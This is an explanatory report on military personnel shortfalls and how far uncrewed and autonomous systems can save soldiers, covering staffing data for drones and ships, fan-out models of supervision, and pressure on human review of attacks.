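# Autonomous systems, military personnel shortfalls and human control over the use of force

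## Why armies are short of people, and what "a human in the loop" means

Many armed forces have fewer people than they need, or fewer than their governments have authorised. Some plan to cover part of the shortfall with uncrewed systems, which are vehicles, aircraft and vessels with nobody aboard. A person may steer them remotely, or they may run partly or wholly on their own software. These systems save people only if each one needs little human labour. Part of that labour is human review, in which a person with authority to refuse checks what a weapon is about to attack. A force that is short of people has a reason to cut back on review as well as other work, so shortfalls could weaken human control over the use of force.

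### Recruits, birth rates and war losses

Germany is short of soldiers relative to its plan to expand the Bundeswehr, its armed forces. The Bundeswehr had 186,200 soldiers in September 2026, according to Wiegold (2026), in *Personalstärke September 2026*. That was slightly fewer than in August but still within the range that German law sets for the expansion. The defence ministry said the October total, not yet published, had passed 190,000. Wiegold (2026) explains in *Bundeswehr-Personalstärke laut Pistorius im Oktober 2026 über 190.000* that 190,000 is the upper limit of the range for 2026 and the lower limit for 2027, and that conscription stays off the agenda while the force remains within the range. If the Bundeswehr stayed at its September strength, it would miss the 2027 minimum.

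In Britain, more people left the armed forces than joined them from early 2022 until late 2025. The Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026) shows that full-time trained strength fell from 132,350 in July 2023 to 126,180 in July 2025, then rose to 127,060 in July 2026. In the year to June 2026, about 14,500 people joined the regular forces and 13,050 left. About three-fifths of the trained leavers resigned before their engagement ended. In surveys, personnel mentioned the strain of service on family life and better opportunities outside.

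Whether Britain still has a shortfall depends on how it is measured. In the UK government's *Military recruitment and retention continues to improve*, ministers complain that they inherited 14 straight years of missed targets. In Forces News' *One-in, one-out as Ministry of Defence confirms British Army is not undermanned*, officials describe the Army as fully manned. Both statements can be true, because "fully manned" means that the Army has enough people to fill the posts the government has authorised, and a government can eliminate a shortfall by authorising fewer posts.

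South Korea's shortfall is harder to fix through recruitment because too few young men have been born. Its fertility rate has stayed below one child per woman since 2018. Defence ministry figures reported by the journalist 송 (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, show 332,000 men aged 20 available in 2019 and 257,000 in 2022, with forecasts of 228,000 for 2035 and 120,000 for 2043. Fewer than that will serve as conscripts, because some fail the medical examination, some do alternative service and some become officers. *대한민국 저출생, 학교→대학→병역→노동시장으로 ‘도미노 충격’* (이, 2026) reports figures from a National Assembly seminar in which the number available for active service falls from about 210,000 in 2025 to somewhere in the 100,000s in 2045. These forecasts are firmer than most because the men who will turn 20 in 2043 were already born in 2023.

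South Korea's defence ministry has an explicit plan to replace soldiers with machines. By 2040 it wants conscripts to make up 37 per cent of the active force, down from 60 per cent, with officers and non-commissioned officers (NCOs) supplying the rest. The whole defence workforce, including civilians and standing reservists, would shrink from about 560,000 to about 500,000. The drone force would grow roughly thirtyfold, although the ministry has disclosed neither the present number nor the target. It also aims to buy over 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030.

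The plan is most specific about the border. Defence minister Ahn Gyu-back wants to cut the troops guarding the fence facing North Korea from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040, subject to reviews at each stage. Soldiers now keep watch along the fence. Under the plan, AI would detect suspicious signs in sensor data and mobile units would investigate. The system is meant to free about 16,000 soldiers, but 송 cautions that people would still have to operate and maintain the equipment, analyse its data and keep its communications working under jamming.

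President Lee Jae Myung's conscription proposal would widen the personnel gap before machines could narrow it. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) reports that he would cut ordinary service from 18 months to 10 and expand the corps of technically skilled NCOs. With a yearly intake of 120,000, equal to the entire male cohort of 2043, 18 months of service would keep 180,000 conscripts in uniform, and 10 months would keep 100,000. Career soldiers and machines would have to cover the difference.

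Ukraine's shortfall comes from fighting. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in February 2026 that 55,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died and many more were missing. A month earlier Mykhailo Fedorov, the incoming defence minister, had told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were seeking some two million people for avoiding service. These figures come from a government at war, and the death toll in particular may be too low. Not all the soldiers absent without leave have deserted, since some return. Ukraine's problem differs from Germany's or South Korea's because its losses fall most heavily on trained people already at the front, and their replacements face the same danger. Ukraine uses ground robots mainly for supply runs under fire, where a robot can prevent a casualty as well as make up for a missing soldier.

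### The American recovery

The US Army's recruiting shortfalls of 2022 and 2023, still often cited in arguments for military robots, have ended. The Washington Examiner's *Army passes active duty recruiting goal ahead of schedule* reports that the Army signed up 44,901 people against a goal of 60,000 in fiscal 2022, and 50,181 against 65,500 in fiscal 2023. (The US fiscal year ends on 30 September.) The Army met its goal in fiscal 2024, helped by a target 10,500 lower than the year before. It reached its goal four months early in fiscal 2025 and again in fiscal 2026, when it had more than 61,500 active-duty contracts by late May, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army meets FY26 recruiting goals* (2026).

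The other services also met their recruiting goals in fiscal 2026. The Navy enlisted 45,112 sailors against a goal of 45,000, the third year in a row it has met its goal (Ceder, 2026, *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*). The Marine Corps took in 31,250 enlisted recruits, which met its goal, according to Stassis (2026, *Marine Corps meets 2026 goal with over 31,000 new recruits*). The Air Force recruited 31,950 people and the Space Force 730 (Stassis, 2026, *Air, Space forces hit recruitment goals, set higher 2027 targets*). The Army Reserve reached its goal of 14,322 for the first time in ten years (Lacdan, 2026, *Army exceeds recruiting projections, revamps approach, harnesses AI*).

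Some weak spots remain. In the year up to June, the Air National Guard reached 92 per cent of its goal to date and the Air Force Reserve 87 per cent (Department of War, 2026). The Army was the only active service to miss the department's benchmark for scores on the entrance test. It was also retraining soldiers from overfull career fields for fields with critical shortages, which suggests that it now lacks particular skills more than it lacks people. The two bad years also left the Army about 30,000 recruits short of its goals, and the shortage will probably move up through the ranks for years as those smaller intakes are promoted.

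The Army's interest in robots has outlasted the recruiting slump because it rests on reducing casualties, a goal that would remain even if the Army had all the recruits it needed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, wants machines to make first contact with the enemy so that fewer soldiers die. His priorities are clearing obstacles, resupplying troops under attack and evacuating the wounded. In one demonstration, an uncrewed vehicle towed and fired a mine-clearing charge while a small drone laid smoke, a job that otherwise exposes engineers to blast and enemy fire. By contrast, ntv's *So planen Südkorea, China und auch Deutschland die Armee ohne Menschen* (2026) links military interest in humanoid robots to a lack of recruits, citing South Korean work on robots that steer a warship and Chinese research into robots for house-to-house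 fighting.

### From remote control to a human out of the loop

An uncrewed machine need not be autonomous, since a person may drive or fly it through a radio link or a cable. Autonomy means that software carries out some function without continuous human direction, and designers can add it one function at a time. A drone may hold its height, follow a route and fly home by itself while its pilot makes every decision about targets. Disputes over autonomous weapons mainly concern two functions, selecting a target and attacking it.

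Suppose a drone finds a vehicle on a road behind the enemy's front line. If the drone is remotely controlled, its pilot notices a dark shape on the screen, judges it to be an army lorry and steers the drone into it. The pilot has attended to that one drone from launch to impact.

The drone could also carry software that searches the road and recognises vehicles. With a **human in the loop**, the software marks the lorry and sends its picture to an operator while the drone circles. The operator studies the picture and approves or rejects the attack. If the operator does not answer, because they are busy or the link has failed, the drone does not attack.

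With a **human on the loop**, the software marks the same lorry and the drone begins its attack at once. The operator watches and can call it off, but may have only seconds to do so. An operator who is busy or hesitates in effect lets the attack proceed.

With a **human out of the loop**, nobody watches while the system searches. People use their judgment beforehand, when they choose the stretch of road, the hours of the search and the kind of vehicle to look for. The software then has to distinguish an ammunition lorry from a civilian one with a similar outline.

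These arrangements differ in what happens if a person does nothing, and in how much labour they need. With a human in the loop, every attack takes somebody's time. With a human on the loop, one person might watch several drones, provided that they do not all need attention at once. With humans out of the loop, the work of control ends at launch.

The US Department of Defense uses different categories in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system can choose and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous one attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The department places operator-supervised weapons between the two. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with the semi-autonomous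 category and "on the loop" with the supervised one.

The match is inexact because an operator may select a group and leave the individual targets to the machine. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes before. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether the commander's original choice still covers each attack. The same difficulty arises with the lorry. If the link drops after the operator has approved the attack, a drone that goes on to hit that lorry is still semi-autonomous. But if the lorry disappears under trees and a second one emerges, no person has selected the second lorry.

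The category depends on how a system is used rather than on its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A commander with too few operators could therefore save operators' time by changing an order or a software setting, without buying anything.

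Weapons that can attack without a human in the loop predate the current debate. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could detect and attack enemy radars by itself, though radars are unusually easy to identify by their emissions. Claims about newer weapons are harder to verify. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. Some analysts concluded the same about the Turkish Kargu-2 from a United Nations report on its use in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

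### The argument for substitution

The case for meeting a shortage of soldiers with machines, and its connection to human control, comes down to four premises.

1. Armed forces lack people whom they need.
2. Machines can do some of the tasks that those people would do.
3. Machines free people only if the work takes less labour with them than the crew it replaces.
4. Required human review limits how far that labour can fall.

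If all four hold, a force that wants to save more people must eventually either accept a limit or reduce the review. The third premise can be put as a sum. Let *c* be the people whom a crewed vehicle ties up, including those who maintain and supply it, and let *k* be the number of machines needed to do the same work. Each machine takes *o* people to operate it, *s* to support it and *r* to review its proposed attacks. The number of people freed is then:

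*c* − *k*(*o* + *s* + *r*)

In an invented example, two machines replace a vehicle that needs ten people. Each machine needs one operator, two support staff and half a reviewer's time, so the two machines need seven people and free three. If the enemy destroys machines so often that the same work takes three of them, they need 10.5 people, half a person more than the vehicle did. Better software can reduce the number of operators per machine (*o*) towards zero, but the machines would still need support staff (*s*) and reviewers (*r*).

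People who study or plan these forces disagree more about some of the premises than others. The first is well founded for Ukraine and for South Korea over the coming decades, contestable for the British Army, and weak for American recruiting in 2026. Few would deny the second for tasks such as carrying supplies or watching a fence, but they disagree about how much of the fighting machines can take on. The third is arithmetic, so the dispute is about whether real machines pass the test. Anduril promises teams of machines under a single operator, while sceptics point to the maintainers, analysts and communications staff who are also needed to keep a system working.

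People disagree most about the fourth premise, starting with the word "required". US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level varies with circumstances. On one reading, a commander who sets the area, the time and the type of target has already exercised that judgment. Others want a person to approve each attack. How much this disagreement matters depends on the task, because review grows with the number of proposed attacks, not the number of machines. A robot that carries ammunition adds nothing to *r*, but a few drones that propose targets every minute could occupy a whole staff.

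## How many people an uncrewed system still needs

The people at the controls may be a small part of the labour behind an uncrewed system. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed surveillance drone that the US Air Force has flown in combat since 2007, is a useful first example because official bodies have examined its staffing several times. A Reaper can stay in the air for 27 hours, so the Air Force can use it to watch one area continuously.

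### The people behind one patrol

Two people fly a Reaper at any moment, a pilot and a sensor operator who controls the cameras, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Air Force counts its work in patrols, or orbits, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night. It assigned ten pilots and ten sensor operators to each patrol, according to Norton's *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2016). Four people working 40 hours each could almost fill one seat for the 168 hours in a week if they did nothing else and never took leave. The Air Force assigned more to allow for days off, leave, administrative duties and professional education. For the Global Hawk, a bigger surveillance drone, the ratio was 15 to one.

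The crew at the controls depends on many other people. A small team near the area of operations launches and lands the aircraft, while crews in the United States fly the rest of the mission over a satellite link. This arrangement keeps most operators at home, but it requires extra pilots at the runway and people to run the communications network. Technicians maintain the aircraft, control station, sensors, weapons and data link. Analysts study the video and any intercepted signals. Norton leaves out the people who provide security, transport and personnel services, because other units supply them.

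The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 212 people by job for one 24-hour patrol, but gives no source for its figures. Only 28 are pilots or sensor operators, including those at the runway. Another 77 do maintenance, 42 analyse video or signals, 39 hold leadership posts, 16 work on weapons and tactics, and 10 coordinate missions.

Other counts are lower. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, from the years when the Air Force still flew the Reaper's predecessor, the Predator, gives about 170 people per patrol for either aircraft. The land-warfare analyst Jack Watling gives a maximum of about 150 for the 2010s. The counts probably differ in which support staff they include. A Global Hawk patrol took about 260 people, including about 160 imagery analysts. An Air Force spokesman explained that the aircraft collected a tremendous amount of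 information, which took a great deal of labour to turn into usable intelligence.

### Why support staff set the floor

A hypothetical example shows how the need for support staff limits how far better software can reduce staffing. Suppose a unit keeps ten machines working round the clock, and each machine needs five operators, who take turns, and seven support staff. The unit needs 10 × (5 + 7) = 120 people. If new software lets one operator supervise five machines at once, ten operators can do the work of 50, and the total falls to 80. Even if the machines needed no operators, the unit would still need 70 support staff.

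In general, with *k* machines and *s* support staff for each, as before, let *w* be the number of operators who must take turns to fill one control seat. Let *f* be the fan-out, the number of machines that one person can supervise without performance falling. The number of operators per machine is then *w*/*f*, and:

people needed = *k*(*w*/*f* + *s*)

As *f* grows, *w*/*f* approaches zero and the total approaches *ks*. The total therefore cannot fall below the support tail, meaning everyone who keeps the machines working without operating them.

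The savings also shrink quickly as fan-out rises. In the example, going from one machine per operator to five frees 40 people. Going from five to ten frees only five more, while cutting one support post from each machine would free ten. Human review would raise the unit's minimum size to 75 people if each machine took half of a reviewer's time.

The Guardian's figures give a similar result. Software that replaced all 28 pilots and sensor operators would leave 184 people on the patrol. The formula is simplified because it assumes a fixed number of support staff per machine. A workshop serving ten machines may need less than ten times the staff of a workshop serving one, and a machine that flies twice as many hours will need more repairs.

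### The Reaper compared with crewed aircraft

Taking the pilot out of the cockpit saved the Air Force fewer people than one might expect. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2021) estimated how many people standard squadrons of 12 aircraft need, including supporting units and a share of administration. An uncrewed Reaper squadron needs about 1,020 people, about a fifth fewer than the 1,260 for a squadron of F-16 fighters. Without the support and administration, the squadrons are nearly the same size, with 380 people for the Reaper and 420 for the F-16. The A-10, a crewed attack aircraft, also has 380. A squadron of uncrewed Global Hawks needs 1,600 people in all, more than either crewed type.

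These figures compare aircraft owned, which is unfair to the Reaper if the task is to watch a road for a week, because a fighter would need repeated refuelling and a succession of fresh pilots. Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, accepts that drones at first seemed to reduce the number of people needed, both for this reason and because nobody had to stand by to rescue a pilot who had been shot down. But the U.S. Air Force then found that it needed more analysts, because a Reaper could intercept signals and collect images over a much wider area than its crew was watching. Commanders also wanted more patrols. By 2016 the Air Force was flying 60 a day with people from more than 30 career fields. At 150 to 170 people each, 60 patrols would take 9,000 to 10,000 people.

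The drone force developed its own personnel shortfall. In 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 authorised posts, a gap of 28 per cent, according to C4ISRNET's *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). Between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2019, the Air Force met its intake target for drone pilots only once and never met its target for sensor operators. Officials told GAO they worried about losing sensor operators to well-paid private-sector jobs.

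Part of the problem was that planners had underestimated the work. GAO's 2014 audit, *Air Force*, found that the crew ratio the service chose in 2008 was too low because it left out some of the units' tasks. The 2020 audit found a similar mistake in training. The Air Force had based the number of instructor posts on a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. It could not fill even those posts, so it temporarily shortened the training. It had also decided in 2017 to let Reaper units alternate between combat and training, after a decade of continuous combat. That policy requires more crews for the same number of patrols.

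The Reaper has since become easier to run. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* reports that the fleet's 182 aircraft can take off and land automatically, and that one operator can control up to three of them. The aircraft can therefore use airfields with no ground station within sight of the runway, which should reduce the number of launch crews. The published counts of 150 to 212 people per patrol predate these changes, so the present number may well be lower. But the changes reduce the work of pilots, who were a small part of those counts.

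The US Army's Gray Eagle, a drone related to the Predator, shows how much staffing depends on what commanders expect of a unit. Norton describes a company of about 128 soldiers with 10 to 12 aircraft, or 11 to 13 people per aircraft, compared with about 32 in CBO's Reaper squadron before any outside support. By 2016 the Gray Eagle could already land itself, and its operators steered it by pointing and clicking. But the Army did not promise a fixed number of continuous patrols, and flew the aircraft only as often as crews, equipment and the tactical situation allowed. Some of the Army's drone units also sent their data to analysts in the United States, who are not included in the company's headcount.

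### Watling's case that automation moves soldiers

Watling, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, argues that armies cannot make up for weak recruiting with robots. In his view, automation moves soldiers to other jobs and often requires new skills. His argument is about land forces and draws on his visits to Ukraine and trials of robotic vehicles he has watched.

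In June 2022 Watling accompanied a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. The drone was autonomous, yet eight people drove into no-man's-land in a convoy, set up a communications array and stayed there for several hours. An operator, a technician and a communications specialist ran the system, and the other five protected them. Electronic-warfare operators also had to survey radio signals in the area before anyone could plan the route, and image analysts had to study the pictures afterwards. Better flight software would not have reduced the number of guards the team needed.

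Watling then imagines an army giving a 12-soldier infantry squad, made up of three fire teams, a surveillance drone and a small tracked robot with a machine gun. The two teams that assault trenches and buildings have to stay as they are, because the robot cannot climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The third team provides covering fire, which the robot can do more accurately than a human gunner. But a soldier has to stay with the robot, because Watling has seen such machines keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate. A second soldier has to stay with the first in case of injury. The drone's operator should not be alone near the enemy either, because they are looking into goggles or at a screen.

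Watling concludes that the squad may become much more lethal without necessarily becoming smaller. His example would still allow a small saving if the robot's two minders also looked after the drone operator. Three people could then replace a team of four, shrinking the squad from 12 to 11.

A larger problem is that the example covers only the size of a squad, not the number of squads an army needs. If one squad with robots could do work that now takes two, the army could manage with fewer soldiers even if each squad stayed the same size. How often that would happen depends on the task. Extra firepower may let fewer people defend open ground, but it does not help much with searching houses or guarding prisoners.

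Repairs add to the number of people needed. Ordinary machine guns are simple, and a platoon can keep them running with help from the battalion's armourer. A platoon of robotic machine guns would have engines, tracks, batteries, sensors, radios and software to maintain. Soldiers cannot lift a broken robot, so the battalion would need a vehicle to tow it, and that vehicle would need its own crew and maintenance. Watling saw autonomous vehicles drive into soft ground and get stuck during trials in the United States and on Salisbury Plain in England. The mechanic who repairs the tracks may not be able to debug the software, and people with that skill have good civilian job prospects.

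An army that relies on drones also needs specialists to find gaps in the enemy's jamming. If the enemy has drones too, front-line units need air defence and electronic protection that they previously did without. Watling calls the result "a redistribution rather than a reduction in headcount".

His article has no staffing data from an army that has reorganised itself around robots, so it cannot show that the redistribution always cancels the saving. It also dates from February 2024, and autonomy has improved since then. But Steckler (2026) found in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still required at least one pilot and that many required a crew.

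### Where the numbers can fall

Watling accepts that armies can save some people by concentrating their robots. Two people could oversee the engagements of a whole anti-tank platoon of robotic missile launchers, whereas robots scattered among the squads would each need minders. But he objects that two people cannot keep watch around the clock, because they need sleep, and that the maintainers would still be needed, only in the support company. Moving soldiers into support can still help Ukraine, where the shortfall comes largely from casualties, because a soldier who repairs robots behind the front is less likely to become a casualty than one in a trench. South Korea would gain less from this in peacetime, because it has too few young men overall.

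Machines that nobody expects to recover need much less repair work. A pilot steers an FPV drone into its target using the drone's camera, so it flies only once. Small reusable drones can also need few support staff. According to Norton, an American infantry brigade had 60 Raven reconnaissance drones and 45 soldiers to fly them and train others. The Air Force treated flying its small drones as a secondary duty, which added no posts to the unit.

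The US Air Force is now applying the idea to larger aircraft. It lost about a dozen Reapers over Iran by Air & Space Forces Magazine's count, and dozens according to Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement*. The service has brought forward its plans for a cheaper and more expendable successor (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses*). The Pentagon's Massed Modular Aircraft project aims to produce a drone that can fly in large enough numbers to absorb losses and still overwhelm air defences (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*).

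Expendable aircraft reduce *s* but increase *k*. If three cheap drones replaced one Reaper and each needed half as many support staff, together they would need 50% more staff than the Reaper. Somebody must still transport, arm and launch each drone, and more cameras produce more video. Expendable aircraft therefore reduce staffing only if support per machine falls by a larger factor than the number of machines rises. For FPV drones it probably does, because factories take over much of the work that a repair shop would do. The factory workers are civilians, so the army shifts part of its work to people it does not have to recruit.

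Armed forces can also transfer support work to civilians. In 2016, American contractors maintained many of the US Air Force's deployed drones. Norton proposed that civilian government employees launch and land Reapers and fly them to and from the area of operations, leaving combat to military crews. This would reduce a shortage of military personnel even if the total number of workers stayed the same. It would help less near a front line, where civilians would face the same dangers as soldiers.

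Better guidance also saves labour, because each task uses up fewer machines. Steckler cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones in Ukraine that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit launches about 1.3 drones for each one that arrives, instead of about seven. Each drone still needs a pilot, but the piloting needed per arrival falls by about four-fifths. The saving per successful attack may be smaller, because the strikes remain imprecise.

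The largest staff reductions for big surveillance drones may come from software that analyses images, since analysts made up about three-fifths of the people behind a Global Hawk patrol. If software did half of their work, the patrol would need about 180 people instead of 260. Watling acknowledges that automated analysis has already reduced the number of people behind a Reaper, but says the number is still well above what earlier aerial reconnaissance required.

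But some of those analysts also help to decide whether an attack is justified. The U.S. Air Force says imagery analysts watching a Reaper's live video can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. They count as support staff, but during an attack they may be the people most likely to notice a mistake. A force that replaced them with software might therefore weaken human review while recording the change as a saving in support staff.

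### What happened when the US Navy cut its crews

The US Navy tried to reduce the number of sailors it needed for its Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship for coastal waters, by giving it a much smaller crew and moving most of the maintenance ashore. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) describes a plan for a core crew of 40, plus 15 to 20 sailors to run whichever set of mission equipment the ship carried. A frigate had about 170 people and a destroyer about 250. The new ship would have no administrative staff aboard, and contractors would fly out to do scheduled maintenance. Three crews would take turns on two ships.

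The first long test was USS *Freedom*'s ten-month deployment to Singapore in 2013. Internal Navy studies had warned that 40 people would be overworked, so the Navy added ten before the ship left. The sailors still slept about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and those in engineering and operations slept less. Earlier studies of 40-person crews had recorded about the same amount of sleep. The newcomers had not finished their training for the ship, so experienced sailors had to teach them on top of their normal work.

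The core crew managed only with help. Sailors who had come to run the mission equipment also stood watches and maintained the engines. They included engineers because the equipment for that deployment included motor boats, but a crew for anti-submarine equipment would not have included them. At least two contractors were aboard at any time, and members of the engineering department told GAO that the ship would not have got under way without the contractors.

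The Navy made the larger core crew of 50 permanent, which was the most the ship could berth without major changes. With three crews for every two ships, that means 75 core sailors per ship, not counting mission crews, contractors and shore staff. GAO also estimated that each ship cost about as much per year as ships with larger crews, or even more, though the Defense Department disputed the comparison.

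Dependence on contractors caused trouble for years afterwards. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2021) found that littoral combat ships relied on contractors for maintenance more than any other Navy ships did. US law generally bars foreign contractors from some of the work, so the Navy paid for Americans to travel overseas. Defense News' *Cannibalized parts, systems that sailors can't fix* (2021) reports that the Navy did not know how to repair many of the commercial systems aboard. When one part broke, its manufacturer had no procedure for fixing it, so the Navy took a working part from another ship. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* says that in 2022 auditors were still recommending that the Navy determine which tasks its own people would do and which contractors would do.

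Small crews were only part of the cause. The Navy was buying the ships while it was still testing them, and *Freedom*'s sailors lost much of their sleep to breakdowns of the generators and other machinery. Officials expected more reliable equipment on later ships to ease the load, but USNI News' *GAO Report on Littoral Combat Ship Program* (2022) lists the failure rate of essential equipment among the fleet's significant problems. The Navy had planned its crews for more reliable ships than it got, and nobody aboard had time to spare for the extra repairs.

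A ship with nobody aboard is even less able to cope with breakdowns. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists reliability among the issues Congress has pursued with the Navy over large uncrewed vessels. Many of the medium-sized vessels the Navy has tested can sail by themselves but have living quarters, so people can work aboard at sea. Breaking Defense reports that *Defiant*, a vessel from the Pentagon's No Manning Required Ship programme, has no provision for a crew. If a pump fails on such a ship, a duplicate has to take over until the ship reaches port, or another vessel has to send a repair party. The Navy intends its large uncrewed vessels to sail with crewed ships, which could send that party, but this would take sailors away from work on their own ship.

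## How many machines one person can supervise

Above the minimum set by support staff, the saving in personnel depends on fan-out (FO), the number of machines one person can supervise. Robotics researchers have calculated and measured fan-out since the early 2000s, and their formula also shows how quickly it falls when machines have to wait for a person.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can work acceptably while unattended. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then needs to restore acceptable performance.

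Suppose a supply robot can drive for eight minutes before it meets something it cannot handle, and its operator needs two minutes to understand the problem and give it a new route. In every ten-minute cycle the robot takes up two minutes of the operator's attention, or a fifth of it. The operator can therefore look after five robots, helping each in turn while the other four drive. In general:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

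With these numbers, the formula gives 8/2 + 1 = 5 robots. The 1 is the robot the operator is helping, and NT/IT is the number that can run by themselves in the meantime.

A designer can raise fan-out by improving either the robot or the controls. If the robot could drive unattended for 18 minutes instead of eight, one operator could handle ten robots. If a clearer display halved the interaction time to one minute, the operator could handle nine with no change to the robot. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) therefore treats autonomy and interface design together when calculating how many robots one person has time to handle.

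Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends partly on trust. An operator who does not trust a robot may check on it every five minutes even if it can drive safely for 20. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead used activity time, which is how long the robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. Researchers can also measure fan-out directly by adding robots until adding another no longer improves the result.

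Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argued that the older formulas overestimate fan-out because neglect time combines what the robot can do with how the person chooses to divide their attention. In three experiments, a model that separated the two predicted the measured fan-out significantly better. More autonomy therefore does not by itself raise fan-out if operators keep checking on the robots.

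### Machines that have to wait

The basic formula also assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. A drone may have to queue while the operator helps another one, or it may fly on in trouble because the operator has not noticed. They added both delays together as waiting time (WT):

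FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

They tested the idea in a simulation where one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones flew along preset routes, and the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and commanded them to arm and fire. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators were slow to notice some problems. Counting the waits still lowered the number by 36 per cent when the drones were automated enough that the operator stepped in only for exceptions. That arrangement resembles a human on the loop, so moving from approving actions to watching for mistakes does not get rid of the waiting.

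Cummings and Mitchell studied delays caused by the operator's own limits, but the same formula can include a wait for somebody else's approval. For the machine with a neglect time of eight minutes and an interaction time of two, adding a two-minute wait to each interaction reduces fan-out from five to 8/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3. A six-minute wait reduces it to 8/(2 + 6) + 1 = 2.

This use of the formula assumes that the operator has to stay with the machine while it waits, for example to keep its camera on a moving lorry. If the operator can leave the drone circling and turn to another, the force needs more drones rather than more operators to make up for the wait. With a six-minute wait, each drone's cycle lasts 16 minutes, of which it spends eight working. One operator could then handle eight drones, but only four would be working at any moment, the same as with five drones and no wait, so the force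 would need three extra aircraft to get the same amount of work done.

Even without waits for approval, the formula gives an upper limit. An operator with five of these machines is busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At that level the operator in the example could manage three and a half machines, so in practice three. In earlier simulations, one operator could manage from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the machines did by themselves.

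### Why swarms do not fit the formula

The formula describes machines that are alike, work independently and run into trouble at different times. In practice, machines often need help at the same time. If a gust of wind or jamming affects all five and each needs two minutes of help, the last one waits eight minutes.

The formula does not fully fit a swarm, which is a group of machines that coordinate with one another. The operator can give an order to the whole group, which raises fan-out. If it takes two minutes to direct a group of ten drones and the group can then work alone for eight, one person can manage five groups, or 50 drones. But the machines also get in one another's way, which lowers fan-out. Drones that take off together may block one another's routes, so a larger swarm can need more attention per machine.

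Perkins found that people need group orders to supervise large numbers of machines, but that these orders make it harder to see and direct any single machine. The researcher Chris Miller went further at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *DoD R&D Efforts in Ground-Control Systems* (2018). Describing the US Navy's work on swarms, he said that individual vehicles in a swarm are beyond their users' effective control.

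That may be acceptable when the swarm is searching a forest or carrying ammunition, but it is a more serious problem when the swarm attacks. One order can send ten drones to search a road. If they find ten vehicles, someone still has to check each one, unless the rules let one approval cover them all.

### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It aimed to put up to 250 small air and ground robots into a few city blocks. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's commanders during the final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

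The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town from above. The team prepared a plan before each mission, and the commander could start it one phase at a time. The commander could also choose a ready-made task, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software would pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their routes and tried to avoid obstacles on their own.

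In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the study, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who chooses a prepared play and adjusts it to the conditions. She says one commander can supervise so many robots because they handle routine work themselves. For example, a drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home without needing anyone's attention.

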